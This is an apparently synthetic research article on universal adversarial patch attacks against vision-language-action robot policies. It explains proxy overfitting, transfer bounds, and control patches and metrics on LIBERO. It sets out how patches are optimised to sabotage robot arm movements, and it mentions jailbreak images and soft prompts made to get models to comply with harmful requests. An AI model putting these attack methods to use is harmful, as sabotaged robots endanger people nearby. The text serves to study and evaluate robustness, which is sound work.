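# Universal Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models and Overfitting to the Proxy Model

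## Robot policies, universal attacks and proxy models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. For example, someone types "put the bowl on the plate", the camera takes a picture of the table, and the network outputs a small arm movement. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats until the bowl is on the plate or time runs out. Roboticists call this kind of controller a policy, and one complete attempt at a task a rollout.

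As with other networks that process images, people can design inputs that make these policies fail. A universal attack uses one printed sticker, or one style of rewording instructions, to cause failures across many tasks and scenes. An attacker usually optimises the attack against an available model, called the proxy model, and then uses it on a robot that may run a different model. A high failure rate on the proxy can occur because the attack exploits a weakness that many policies share, or because it has overfitted to a quirk of the proxy and will have little effect on other models.

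### From a camera frame to a movement

OpenVLA, an open-source policy with about seven billion parameters, is the proxy or victim in much of the research on these attacks. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a chain of four functions: vision encoder, projector, language model and action head. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes it in detail.

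The camera frame enters as an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder, which consists of two pretrained networks side by side, cuts the image into 256 small squares and turns each square into an embedding, a long list of numbers. One network, SigLIP, mostly contributes information about what things are, while the other, DINOv2, adds finer spatial detail. The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts the embeddings into the format in which the language model receives words. After this step, each image square is a token in a sequence, just like the word "bowl".

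The language model, Llama 2, takes the image and instruction tokens and predicts the tokens that follow. OpenVLA's developers retrained it to predict movements instead of text. They overwrote the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary with action tokens, each standing for one of 256 narrow intervals, or bins, on a scale of movement. The model produces seven action tokens per time step: three for the displacement of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The action head turns them back into numbers for the motors. The whole cycle runs about six times a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

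The model has no separate, checkable record of where the bowl is. The pixels of a sticker enter the same token sequence as the pixels of the bowl. The action tokens come after all the image tokens, and the language model can draw on every earlier token when it predicts them. A sticker in the corner of the frame can therefore change the movement without covering anything. But Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that pushes the prediction into the next bin hardly changes the arm's movement. A useful attack on a robot has to cause large errors, or small ones that are consistently in the same direction.

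Other policies often keep the first three stages and change the last. Three kinds of action head come up repeatedly:

- **Discrete tokens.** This is OpenVLA's own scheme, in which the policy chooses among bins, one token after another.
- **Direct regression.** A small network maps the language model's final internal states straight to continuous numbers. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted OpenVLA with such a head, trained it to minimise the absolute difference from the demonstrated movements, and had it predict eight time steps at once. With these and a few other changes, average success on a standard simulated benchmark rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.
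- **Flow matching.** The policy in *π0* (2024) starts from random noise and refines it in several steps, along a learned velocity field, into a short sequence of movements.

The choice of action head limits how much of an attack can transfer between policies. A sticker optimised to raise the probability of a wrong action bin targets an output that a regression or flow-matching policy doesn't have. The sticker may still disrupt the earlier stages of such a policy, but only as a by-product of that optimisation.

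### Most policies have a public ancestor

Most developers build a VLA model by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, on robot demonstrations. The pretrained model is the policy's ancestor. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces two policies, OpenVLA and UniVLA, to Prismatic-7B and a third, π0.5, to PaliGemma-3B. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which presents an open robot system, adds Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and SmolVLM to the list of recent ancestors. Anyone can download the models on this short list.

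Octo, a policy with only 93 million parameters, is an exception because it was not built from a vision-language model. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes it as purpose-built. But Octo and OpenVLA both learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings, and OpenVLA's developers adopted Octo's weighting of the individual datasets. Two policies can therefore behave similarly because they share training data, even if they inherited no model weights in common.

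It is not obvious how much of the pretrained ancestor survives fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues argue that most of it should, because robot data is far smaller and narrower than the data used to train the ancestor. OpenVLA's training set, for instance, holds 970,000 robot demonstrations, whereas its components were probably trained on trillions of tokens of internet text and images. But OpenVLA's developers went through their robot data 27 times and updated every part of the network, including the vision encoder. In side-by-side trials reported in *OpenVLA*, policies with a retrained vision encoder succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for policies with a frozen one. Fine-tuning therefore has to change the vision encoder, the first part of the network to process a sticker, if the robot is to work well. Neither argument settles whether a weakness of the ancestor remains in the policy,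 so this has to be measured for each policy.

### Patches, proxies and victims

The sticker in these attacks is an adversarial patch, a small image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to mislead a network when the patch is in view. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with image classifiers. In its best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues suspected that classifiers learn to pick out the most salient item because they must give one label to a picture of several things, and that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object.

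A robot policy outputs actions instead of a label, so an attack disrupts the robot's movements. For the robot with the bowl and the plate, a coaster-sized patch on the table may make the gripper close on empty air beside the bowl, make the arm carry the bowl past the plate, or stop the arm altogether.

The type of attack depends on which model was used to make the coaster. If the maker had the weights of the policy that runs this robot and used its gradients to optimise the patch, the attack is white-box. If the maker optimised the patch on another model, that model is the proxy (many papers write "surrogate"), the robot's policy is the victim, and any effect the patch has on the victim is called transfer. The proxy may be another VLA model or, as in the work of Pang and colleagues, the public model from which the victim was derived, which has never controlled a robot.

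"Universal" can mean that an attack works across images or across models, and the two are easily confused. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used the word for a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images, and treated universality across models as a second property to be tested separately. The researchers computed one pattern for each of six classifiers and tried every pattern on all six. The pattern made for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's own answers, but only between 39% and 46% of the answers of the other five. The pattern made for VGG-19 transferred better. It changed 77.8% of VGG-19's answers, 73.5% on the closely related VGG-16, and between 53% and 64% on the remaining four. Two patterns that work about equally well on their own networks can therefore differ a good deal in how well they work on others.

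### What the attacker optimises

The usual recipe for a universal patch fits on one line. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, slightly adapted, the attacker looks for

$$
\delta^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\mathrm{area}(\delta) < \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D,\; T\sim\mathcal{T}} \left[ J\big(\hat{\pi};\, P(x,\delta,T),\, c\big) \right]
$$

Here δ is the patch and ρ is the limit on its size. The pair (x, c) is a camera frame and its instruction, drawn from a collection D. T is a random placement, with some rotation and skew, and P pastes the patch into the frame at that placement. The proxy is π̂, and J is a loss that grows as the proxy's behaviour gets worse. It might be the distance between the movements the proxy predicts with and without the patch in view. 𝔼 is the average over frames, instructions and placements. In practice the attacker samples a batch of frames and placements, computes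 the average loss, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this thousands of times.

For the robot at the table, the average covers frames with the bowl on the left and right, the arm raised and lowered, and the patch near the plate and far from it. A patch that works only when the bowl is in one spot scores badly, which is why the result is universal across scenes. But the formula contains only one fixed policy, π̂, so a patch that exploits an oddity of π̂ scores just as well as one that exploits something every policy has.

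Lu and colleagues therefore define transfer by a separate quantity, the expected damage over a family Π of victim policies that the attacker could not use:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D,\; T\sim\mathcal{T}} \left[ J_{\mathrm{eval}}\big(\pi;\, P(x,\delta^{\star},T),\, c\big) \right]
$$

The attacker can't maximise this because they have no access to the victim models. It can only be measured afterwards, and the result depends heavily on which models are in Π. If they are all closely related to the proxy, almost any patch will look transferable.

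A second gap lies between J and J_eval. J usually scores single frames, often from recordings of successful demonstrations. J_eval depends on the outcome of the whole task, such as whether the bowl ends up on the plate after a hundred or more movements. After the first bad movement, the camera may show scenes unlike any in D, and the policy may recover or get worse. Researchers therefore rely on complete rollouts and not on prediction errors alone.

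### LIBERO and BridgeData V2

Most of those rollouts take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it for a different purpose, to study how a robot that learns one task after another retains what it knows. Attack researchers use it as a fixed examination. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task for fine-tuning:

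- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand, so the policy has to use the spatial words in the instruction to pick the right one.
- **Object.** The layout stays the same, and each task asks for a different object.
- **Goal.** Objects and layout both stay the same, and only the thing to be done with them changes.
- **Long.** Ten longer tasks with varied objects and several stages, which Liu and colleagues split off from a larger suite of 100.

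A typical evaluation runs each task 50 times, or 500 rollouts per suite, and reports the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. (Some papers report the failure rate, which is 100% minus the success rate.) The success rate without an attack, or clean rate, varies a lot between suites and also between laboratories. *OpenVLA* reports clean rates of 88.4% on Object and 53.7% on Long for fine-tuned OpenVLA policies. Pang and colleagues measured a clean rate of 68.8% for OpenVLA on Object, almost twenty points lower. A success rate under attack therefore means little without the clean rate from the same experiment.

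*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 60,096 trajectories recorded on a real robot arm, the inexpensive WidowX 250, in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens. People steered the arm by remote control in 50,365 of the recordings, and a script controlled it in the other 9,731. The collectors moved cameras and swapped objects after every 50 recordings, so the images vary far more than LIBERO's do. In attack research, the recordings supply D, the frames on which an attacker optimises a patch before testing it in LIBERO or on a physical robot. The test has to happen elsewhere because researchers can't run a policy inside recordings to see whether an attack makes it fail.

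### Two ways to misjudge the danger

Suppose a company has built its own policy and wants to know whether stickers can sabotage it. The easiest test is to download patches that other people optimised on OpenVLA and put them in front of the robot. If the robot still places bowls on plates, the test shows only that patches fitted to OpenVLA don't work on this policy, but the company may conclude that the policy is robust. Lu and colleagues make this criticism of the field in general. Published patches tend to be tuned to one model and fail on others, which makes policies look safer than they are. An attacker with a better proxy, perhaps the model the policy was derived from, could still succeed without accessing the company's system while preparing the attack.

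The opposite mistake is to assume that a white-box result carries over to a private policy. In the first patch attacks on VLA models, Wang and colleagues optimised a patch on the OpenVLA policy for LIBERO's Long suite and raised that policy's failure rate from 46.3% to 100%. The 100% figure applies to anyone who deploys that public checkpoint unchanged, because any outsider can download the weights and repeat the optimisation. For a company with a private policy, it is closer to an upper bound, because the result doesn't show whether an attacker without the company's weights could find a patch that works on its robot.

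## What overfitting to a proxy means

A paper that calls its attack universal or transferable may have shown any of four things:

- The attack works only on the proxy, however many scenes and tasks it covers.
- The attack works on the proxy and its relatives, meaning policies that started from the same weights or the same ancestor.
- The same example works on unrelated models. One printed patch, pixel for pixel, makes all of them fail.
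- The same method works on every model if the attacker reruns it on each one, but the resulting patches differ and do little to each other's victims.

Researchers can tell these apart by testing on more than one kind of victim. In the table, a patch "works" if it lowers the success rate more than an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place does. All four claims also require the patch to work on the proxy itself.

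| Claim | Proxy's patch on a relative | Proxy's patch on an unrelated model | New patch for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proxy | No effect | No effect | Not tested |
| The proxy's relatives | Works | No effect | Not tested |
| Same example, unrelated models | Usually works | Works | Not tested |
| Same method, different examples | Little effect | Little effect | Works each time |

Testing one victim model rarely settles which row applies. For example, Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA as their proxy. Their patch cut the simulated success rate of a policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA from 98.25% to 5.75%, but it cut that of π0, which has a different backbone, only from 92% to 86%. The first result alone would look like a general threat to VLA models. An unrelated victim must also have different training data from the proxy, and even Octo and OpenVLA share some of theirs.

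An adversarial example can overfit to its proxy model even when the method that produced it exploits a weakness that other models share. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) optimised patches separately on π0 and its successor, π0.5. The patches made π0 fail at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and π0.5 at 99.3%. When the patches were swapped, the π0 patch made π0.5 fail at only 8.9% of such tasks, and the π0.5 patch made π0 fail at 24.7%. They conclude that the two policies share the weakness, but that the patch exploiting it is specific to one model.

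Successful attacks on every model are still fairly weak evidence that the models share a particular flaw, because an attacker with full access to the gradients can break most undefended networks in some way. The evidence is stronger if the attacks disrupt the same part of each model, and if attacks of the same size on other parts are less effective.

### When a shift in the proxy carries over

Why would a patch optimised on one policy affect another at all? Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument, which concerns the features that come out of the vision encoder and projector. Write f_p(x) for the proxy's features on a camera frame x, and f_v(x) for the victim's, each as a row of d numbers. The argument assumes that a fixed matrix A converts the proxy's features into the victim's, apart from a residual e(x):

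$$
f_v(x) = f_p(x)\,A + e(x)
$$

Now let x̃ be the same frame with the patch in it. Subtracting the equation for x from the equation for x̃ gives the victim's displacement Δ_v in terms of the proxy's displacement Δ_p:

$$
\Delta_v = \Delta_p A + \big(e(\tilde{x}) - e(x)\big)
$$

Suppose that the patch changes the residual by at most ε. The length of a sum is at least the length of one term minus the length of the other, so ‖Δ_v‖ is at least ‖Δ_p A‖ − ε. The matrix A also has a smallest singular value, σ_min(A), which is the factor by which it scales the direction that it shrinks most. It can't shrink Δ_p by more than that. Therefore

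$$
\|\Delta_v\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_p\| - \varepsilon
$$

Lu and colleagues prove this and use it to justify maximising the displacement on the proxy, because a larger shift in the proxy forces a larger shift in the victim if σ_min(A) is not small and ε is modest. The algebra is correct, but whether it explains transfer between real policies depends on whether those two conditions hold.

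A case with two features shows how a patch can fail to transfer. Let A = diag(1, 0.01), so that, apart from the residual, the victim's first feature equals the proxy's and its second is one hundredth of the proxy's. Suppose a patch displaces the proxy's features by 10 and changes the residual by at most 0.2. If the displacement is all in the first feature, the victim's features move by between 9.8 and 10.2, and the patch transfers. If it is all in the second, A reduces it to 0.1, so the victim's features move by at most 0.3, and the residual may cancel the movement entirely.

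The bound is 0.01 × 10 − 0.2 = −0.1 for both patches. A length can't be negative, so the bound rules nothing out. It would be informative only if the proxy's displacement exceeded 20.

A loss that rewards only the size of the displacement gives both patches the same score. If the attacker's pixels happen to move the second feature more easily than the first, the optimisation will favour the second feature and the patch will overfit. In this linear picture, overfitting to a proxy means that most of the displacement is in directions that A nearly erases. But an empty bound doesn't predict that the attack will fail, because the bound describes the worst direction. A displacement split equally between the two features, about 7.1 in each, would still move the victim by at least 6.9.

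The guarantee also fails if the victim has fewer features than the proxy, because A must then map some direction to zero. The attack of Lu and colleagues maximises the sum of absolute changes instead of the ordinary length, and for that measure the first term of the bound shrinks by a factor of √d, which is 64 for 4,096 features. Finally, the bound does not extend past the projector, so a victim whose features change a lot may still put the bowl on the plate if its later layers are insensitive to that kind of change.

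#### Does the evidence support the bound?

Lu and colleagues report two measurements in support of the linear assumption. A linear regression from proxy features to victim features has an R² of about 0.654, so it accounts for roughly 65% of the variance in the victim's features. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions in the two feature spaces that vary together, gives correlations close to 1 for the top pairs.

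R² and the top canonical correlations don't constrain σ_min(A) much. If we remove the residual from the example above, the regression fits perfectly and R² is 1. Both canonical correlations are also 1, because a feature that is always one hundredth of another correlates perfectly with it. Yet σ_min(A) is still 0.01. The top correlations also describe the best-matched directions by construction, whereas σ_min(A) depends on the worst. The measurements therefore show that the two models share some directions, so a patch could transfer, but not that an optimised patch will use those directions.

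The R² leaves about 35% of the variance unexplained, which is a lot if the residual is supposed to be modest. But the bound requires a limit on how much the residual changes when the patch appears, and finding that limit requires patched frames. Lu and colleagues describe the comparison as "on the same inputs", but don't mention patched frames or name the victim. The choice of inputs can matter. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that images from a different distribution significantly changed some common similarity scores, and that two models may rely to different extents on features that occur together in the test images. It also reports that similarity on familiar images correlated with similarity on unfamiliar ones, so a measurement on clean frames is some evidence about patched ones, but not enough to set ε.

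Anyone with both models could easily test this directly by fitting A on clean frames, running the patched frames through both models, and comparing the predicted shift Δ_p A with the victim's actual shift. This would measure the direction the patch uses, which matters more than the worst direction in the whole space.

### Two meanings of "representation space"

Lu and colleagues optimise their patch in feature space, meaning that they measure the loss there. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks in representation space generally fail to transfer, while attacks in data space can succeed. This does not contradict Lu and colleagues' approach, because Gupta and colleagues use "space" to mean where the attacker applies the perturbation.

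| Attack | Perturbation applied to | Loss measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' patches | Pixels | Actions |
| Lu and colleagues' patch | Pixels | Mainly internal features |
| Gupta and colleagues, data space | Pixels or text | Output |
| Gupta and colleagues, representation space | Internal features | Output |

A sticker changes pixels, whichever loss its maker used. Measuring the loss on internal features may even help the attack transfer to other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, found that targeted attacks transferred better when they were aimed at intermediate features than at the classifier's final scores.

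The theoretical argument of Gupta and colleagues uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input x into features φ(x) and takes a weighted sum of them, w · φ(x). The second has the same features in rotated coordinates, Q⁻¹φ(x), and weights rotated to match, so its output is identical. An attack on the input therefore changes both outputs equally. But adding a vector δ directly to the features changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), and for a random rotation Q these two changes are almost unrelated.

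With H features, the share of the damage that carries over averages zero and has a typical size of about √(2/(πH)). For 4,096 features, the typical size is about 1.2%, and the share is negative half the time. The probability that the share is 10% or more in either direction is below three in a billion.

The same example helps to interpret Lu and colleagues' linear bound. A rotation preserves lengths, so its smallest singular value is 1, which is the ideal case for the bound. Gupta and colleagues prove that representation-space attacks fail in this same case. Both results hold because a pixel change passes through the victim's own encoder, which maps it into the victim's coordinates, whereas a vector added to the features bypasses the encoder.

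#### Experiments with classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They then optimised a single perturbation to make 20 images of one class be classified as another. Perturbations applied to the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. When the perturbation was applied to an internal layer instead, it worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on new ones. Perturbations to the first layer occasionally transferred, possibly because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Optimising on up to seven classifiers at once didn't improve transfer.

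The experiments on language models used soft prompts, artificial word vectors that correspond to no actual text. A set of 80 vectors was optimised to make one model comply with harmful requests, then fed to other models with the same vector length. The soft prompts almost never worked on independently developed models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, made by fine-tuning it on three different datasets, and many worked as well on another version as on the one they were optimised for.

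The average cosine similarity of these models' features was above 0.9 between fine-tuned siblings and below 0.05 between independent models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score that ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the siblings but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models. Two models can therefore have a nearly perfect CKA score and still not share soft prompts.

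#### Images and the projector

The experiments with vision-language models are closest to robot policies. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and, separately, Rando and colleagues failed to transfer image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. To explain these failures, Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on pairs of models from the Prismatic family, which OpenVLA was built from, and tested each suffix on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% within a single attack, and was higher when the victim had the same language model as the proxies. The choice of vision encoder made little difference.

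Their explanation is that text is the real data of such a model, while an image acts more like a perturbation of the language model's internal features, because it arrives through a projector that differs from model to model. To test this, they bypassed the vision encoder and projector by optimising noise directly on an image's post-projector features, against the language model alone. When they inserted the result into other vision-language models, the attack transferred this time.

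The abstract attributes that exception to sufficient alignment "in post-projector space", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements. Using 100 ordinary test images, Gupta and colleagues found no pair of models with similar features just after the projector, but models with the same language model had very similar features in its final layer. A more consistent reading is that the language models processed the inserted features in much the same way, and that the attack transferred because, unlike a physical sticker, it never had to pass through a second projector.

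If this explanation holds for robots, a patch should transfer well to policies fine-tuned from the proxy, which inherit its projector, and poorly to policies with a different one. Lu and colleagues' results on OpenVLA's descendant and on π0 fit that pattern, but I would not rely on this heavily, since π0 also differs in its training data and action head. A jailbreak is also far more demanding than sabotage because the image has to produce a specific kind of compliance for any request, while a robot fails if its gripper closes ten centimetres from the bowl. Gupta and colleagues suggest that their strict goal may make the images unusually model-specific, and they note that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

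### Brittle features that many models learn

The linear argument takes it for granted that models have directions in common. Research on image classifiers had already proposed a reason why they should. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to predict the label, but that tiny changes to the image can reverse. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

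$$
\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0
$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones.

The main experiment faintly altered each image in a training set until a classifier assigned it a randomly chosen target class, then labelled the image as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered until the classifier called it a cat, then labelled "cat". The labels look like nonsense to a person, but a new classifier trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Accuracy was 43.7% even when every class had a fixed wrong target,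 so that the visible content misled the new classifier. The faint changes must therefore have contained real information that classifiers use to recognize the target classes.

On this account, adversarial examples transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five architectures and found that adversarial examples from the original classifier more often fooled those that learned more from the relabelled images. But not every adversarial example is of this kind. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately constructed perturbations that did not transfer, and they are proxy artifacts in a strict sense because a new classifier could learn nothing useful from them either.

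Universal attacks appear to contain less of the shared information. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with one universal perturbation per target class instead of a separate perturbation for each image, and the best accuracy fell from 74.5% to 23.2%. So it is risky to assume that a universal patch transfers just because ordinary adversarial examples often do.

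#### Slightly robust proxies

If brittle features differ between networks, attacks should transfer better from a proxy that relies less on them. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this with ResNet-50 proxies that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, at different strengths. The attacks aimed to make other networks give a chosen wrong label. Replacing an ordinary proxy with a slightly robust one raised the success rate from 40.0% to 78.8% on VGG-16, and from 3.9% to 33.4% on a vision transformer. A somewhat more robust proxy raised it from 0.4% to 26.7% on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, as was OpenVLA's SigLIP encoder. Making the proxy even more robust reduced transfer, presumably because such a network ignores many of the features that ordinary victims use.

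They also altered the pixels of one image until its representation in the proxy's last hidden layer resembled that of a second image, then checked whether the two representations were also similar in the victim. With an ordinary proxy and the vision transformer as victim, their cosine similarity in the victim was only 0.066. It peaked at 0.206 with slightly robust proxies. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks share few features, and that attacks that transfer between them may depend on a handful of very vulnerable ones. A perturbation that greatly changes a proxy's representation can therefore barely change a victim's, as in the two-feature example. Adversarial training of a whole VLA model would take a great deal of computation, so Lu and colleagues imitate its effect with faint perturbations during optimisation.

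Later work has qualified the case for robust proxies. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) picked ten proxies of varying robustness from 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, attacked the other defended models with nine methods, and found no consistent relationship between robustness and transfer. The result leaves room for a benefit from slight robustness, because all of those models had defences, while Springer and colleagues mainly compared slight robustness with none. A benefit that rises and then falls as robustness increases would also barely show up in a correlation. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that more robust models had more similar internal representations, yet disagreed more often in their predictions. Finding that two policies have similar features therefore can't replace testing the patch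 on both.

#### Later explanations of transfer

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also qualifies the account of Ilyas and colleagues. It found that non-robust features were useful for ordinary supervised classification but nearly useless under three forms of self-supervised training, and that adversarial examples hardly transferred between these training methods. Non-robust features may thus be shortcuts specific to a training method. This suggests testing attacks on victim robot policies whose vision encoders were trained in different ways. OpenVLA combines two differently trained encoders, SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

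A newer explanation starts from superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so changing one concept also changes others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses this idea to reinterpret the relabelling result, proposing that a new classifier can learn from the perturbations because they combine useful circuits that interfere with each other. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derive when such attacks should transfer. They prove, for a simple linear network, that two models whose features differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attack on the input, which agrees with the data-space result of Gupta and colleagues.

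Stevinson and colleagues then varied how strongly the inputs in an artificial dataset correlated with each other. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The rate rose to 33% when pairs of inputs were correlated and to 98% when all inputs were. In that last case, the networks arranged their features almost identically, although they shared no weights. These rates come from tiny networks, but the researchers also found the predicted interference patterns in vision transformers trained on real images, and the patterns were similar across random seeds. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, not that it is always the cause.

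## Separating the attack from occlusion and chance

A robot can fail with an adversarial patch in view for reasons unrelated to the pattern on the patch. The patch may cover the bowl, any strange object on the table may disrupt the policy, or the policy might have failed anyway. None of these failures is evidence that the attack transfers, so researchers have to measure them separately before claiming that it does.

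### Control patches and clean runs

The main control is an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. Pang and colleagues use two such patches, one of random noise and one of plain mid-grey. The grey patch only covers part of the scene, while the noise patch also adds a high-contrast texture that the policy has probably never encountered. On UniVLA, noise lowered the success rate by 25.5 points and grey by 18.7. Both patches lowered it by about 20 points on OpenVLA and about 2 on π0.5, so a control patch's effect on one policy is a poor predictor of its effect on another. Neither patch resembles a real object, but Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their optimised patches look like the joints of a robot arm. A picture of an arm would be a stricter control for those.

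A patch's size matters as much as its content. Tae and Lee's patch, optimised on π0, made π0.5 fail at 8.9% of the tasks it could otherwise do. A noise patch of the same size made it fail at 6.5%, so optimisation added only 2.4 percentage points. A patch optimised on π0.5 made π0 fail at 24.7%, but the noise patch they tried on π0 had a quarter of the area, so we can't tell how much damage a full-sized noise patch would have done.

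The experiment also needs its own rollouts with no patch, because clean success rates differ between laboratories. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA's clean rate was 76.5% for Wang and colleagues and 68.75% for Pang and colleagues, and that gap is larger than some published transfer effects. The problem is worse on physical robots, where Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found that swapping the sides of a camera and a bin changed one policy's completion rate by 22 points. His remedy is to alternate the conditions at random within one session, without telling the operator which is running. For a patch experiment, that would mean mixing the clean, noise and optimised runs instead of doing them on different days.

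### Excess drop and relative attack success

Write s_clean for the success rate without a patch, s_control for the rate with an unoptimised patch, and s_attacked for the rate with the optimised one. Two measures are useful:

$$
\text{excess drop} = (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{attacked}}) - (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{control}}) = s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{attacked}}
$$

$$
\text{relative attack success} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{attacked}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}
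$$

The excess drop is the part of the damage that depends on the optimised pattern. The clean rate cancels out of it, but is still needed to measure how much harm the control did.

Relative attack success, which Tae and Lee use, corrects for a different problem by giving an attack no credit for tasks that the policy fails anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which presents a natural-looking patch, counts every failure as an attack success, so it reports an "attack success rate" of 23.5% with no patch. On the same scale, an unoptimised patch scores 39.5%, and the older black-box attack used as the baseline scores 42.3%, only 2.8 points more.

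Relative attack success is a net figure, so a patch that makes ten tasks fail and happens to make three others succeed is counted as causing seven failures. The value can be negative, as it was in two of Tae and Lee's transfer tests.

#### OpenVLA and UniVLA with a patch from their ancestor

Pang and colleagues optimised patches on Prismatic-7B, the model from which both policies were derived. The figures below are success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The optimised patch in these figures is the strongest of those fitted to LIBERO frames.

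| | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Grey patch | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Noise patch | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Optimised patch | 33.20% | 45.95% |
| Total drop | 35.6 points | 47.1 points |
| Excess drop over noise | 15.8 points | 21.6 points |
| Relative attack success | 52% | 51% |

The optimised patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 35.6 points, while noise lowered it by 19.8. More than half of the damage therefore needed no optimisation, and only the remaining 15.8 points support the claim that OpenVLA inherited a weakness from its ancestor. EDPA, an earlier attack that Pang and colleagues adapted for comparison, lowered the success rate by 22.6 points, only 2.8 more than noise did.

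For UniVLA, the excess drop is 21.6 points over noise and 28.4 over grey. Noise, the more damaging control, is the safer choice because an optimised patch is usually a high-contrast texture too.

UniVLA had more successes to lose, so its larger total drop doesn't necessarily mean it is more vulnerable. In relative terms, the attack did equally well on both policies. But noise alone has a relative attack success of 29% on OpenVLA and 27% on UniVLA, so this measure still includes the effect of occlusion. Dividing the excess drop by s_control accounts for both occlusion and the difference in initial successes. The result is 32% for each policy, meaning that the optimised pattern removed about a third of the successes that survived a noise patch.

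The choice of measure can also change how results are explained. Pang and colleagues report that the optimised patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate more than noise did, with the largest gap on the Spatial suite (27.2 points) and the smallest on Long (8.3 points). They attribute this difference to the precise localisation that Spatial tasks demand and to the many other ways in which long tasks fail. But noise had already cut the success rate on Long to 21.5%, so the patch could lower it by at most another 21.5 points. As a share of the success rate that remained under noise, the patch removed 41% on Spatial and 39% on Long, compared with 29% on Object and 23% on Goal. By this measure, Long is nearly as vulnerable as Spatial, so there is little difference between the two suites to explain.

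#### Why noise costs 20 points in one study and 5 in another

The supplement of Lu and colleagues also lists a noise patch on OpenVLA, but the average success rate fell only from 76.5% to 71.7%. Wang and colleagues published the same figures as failure rates, so Lu and colleagues seem to have taken them from that work.

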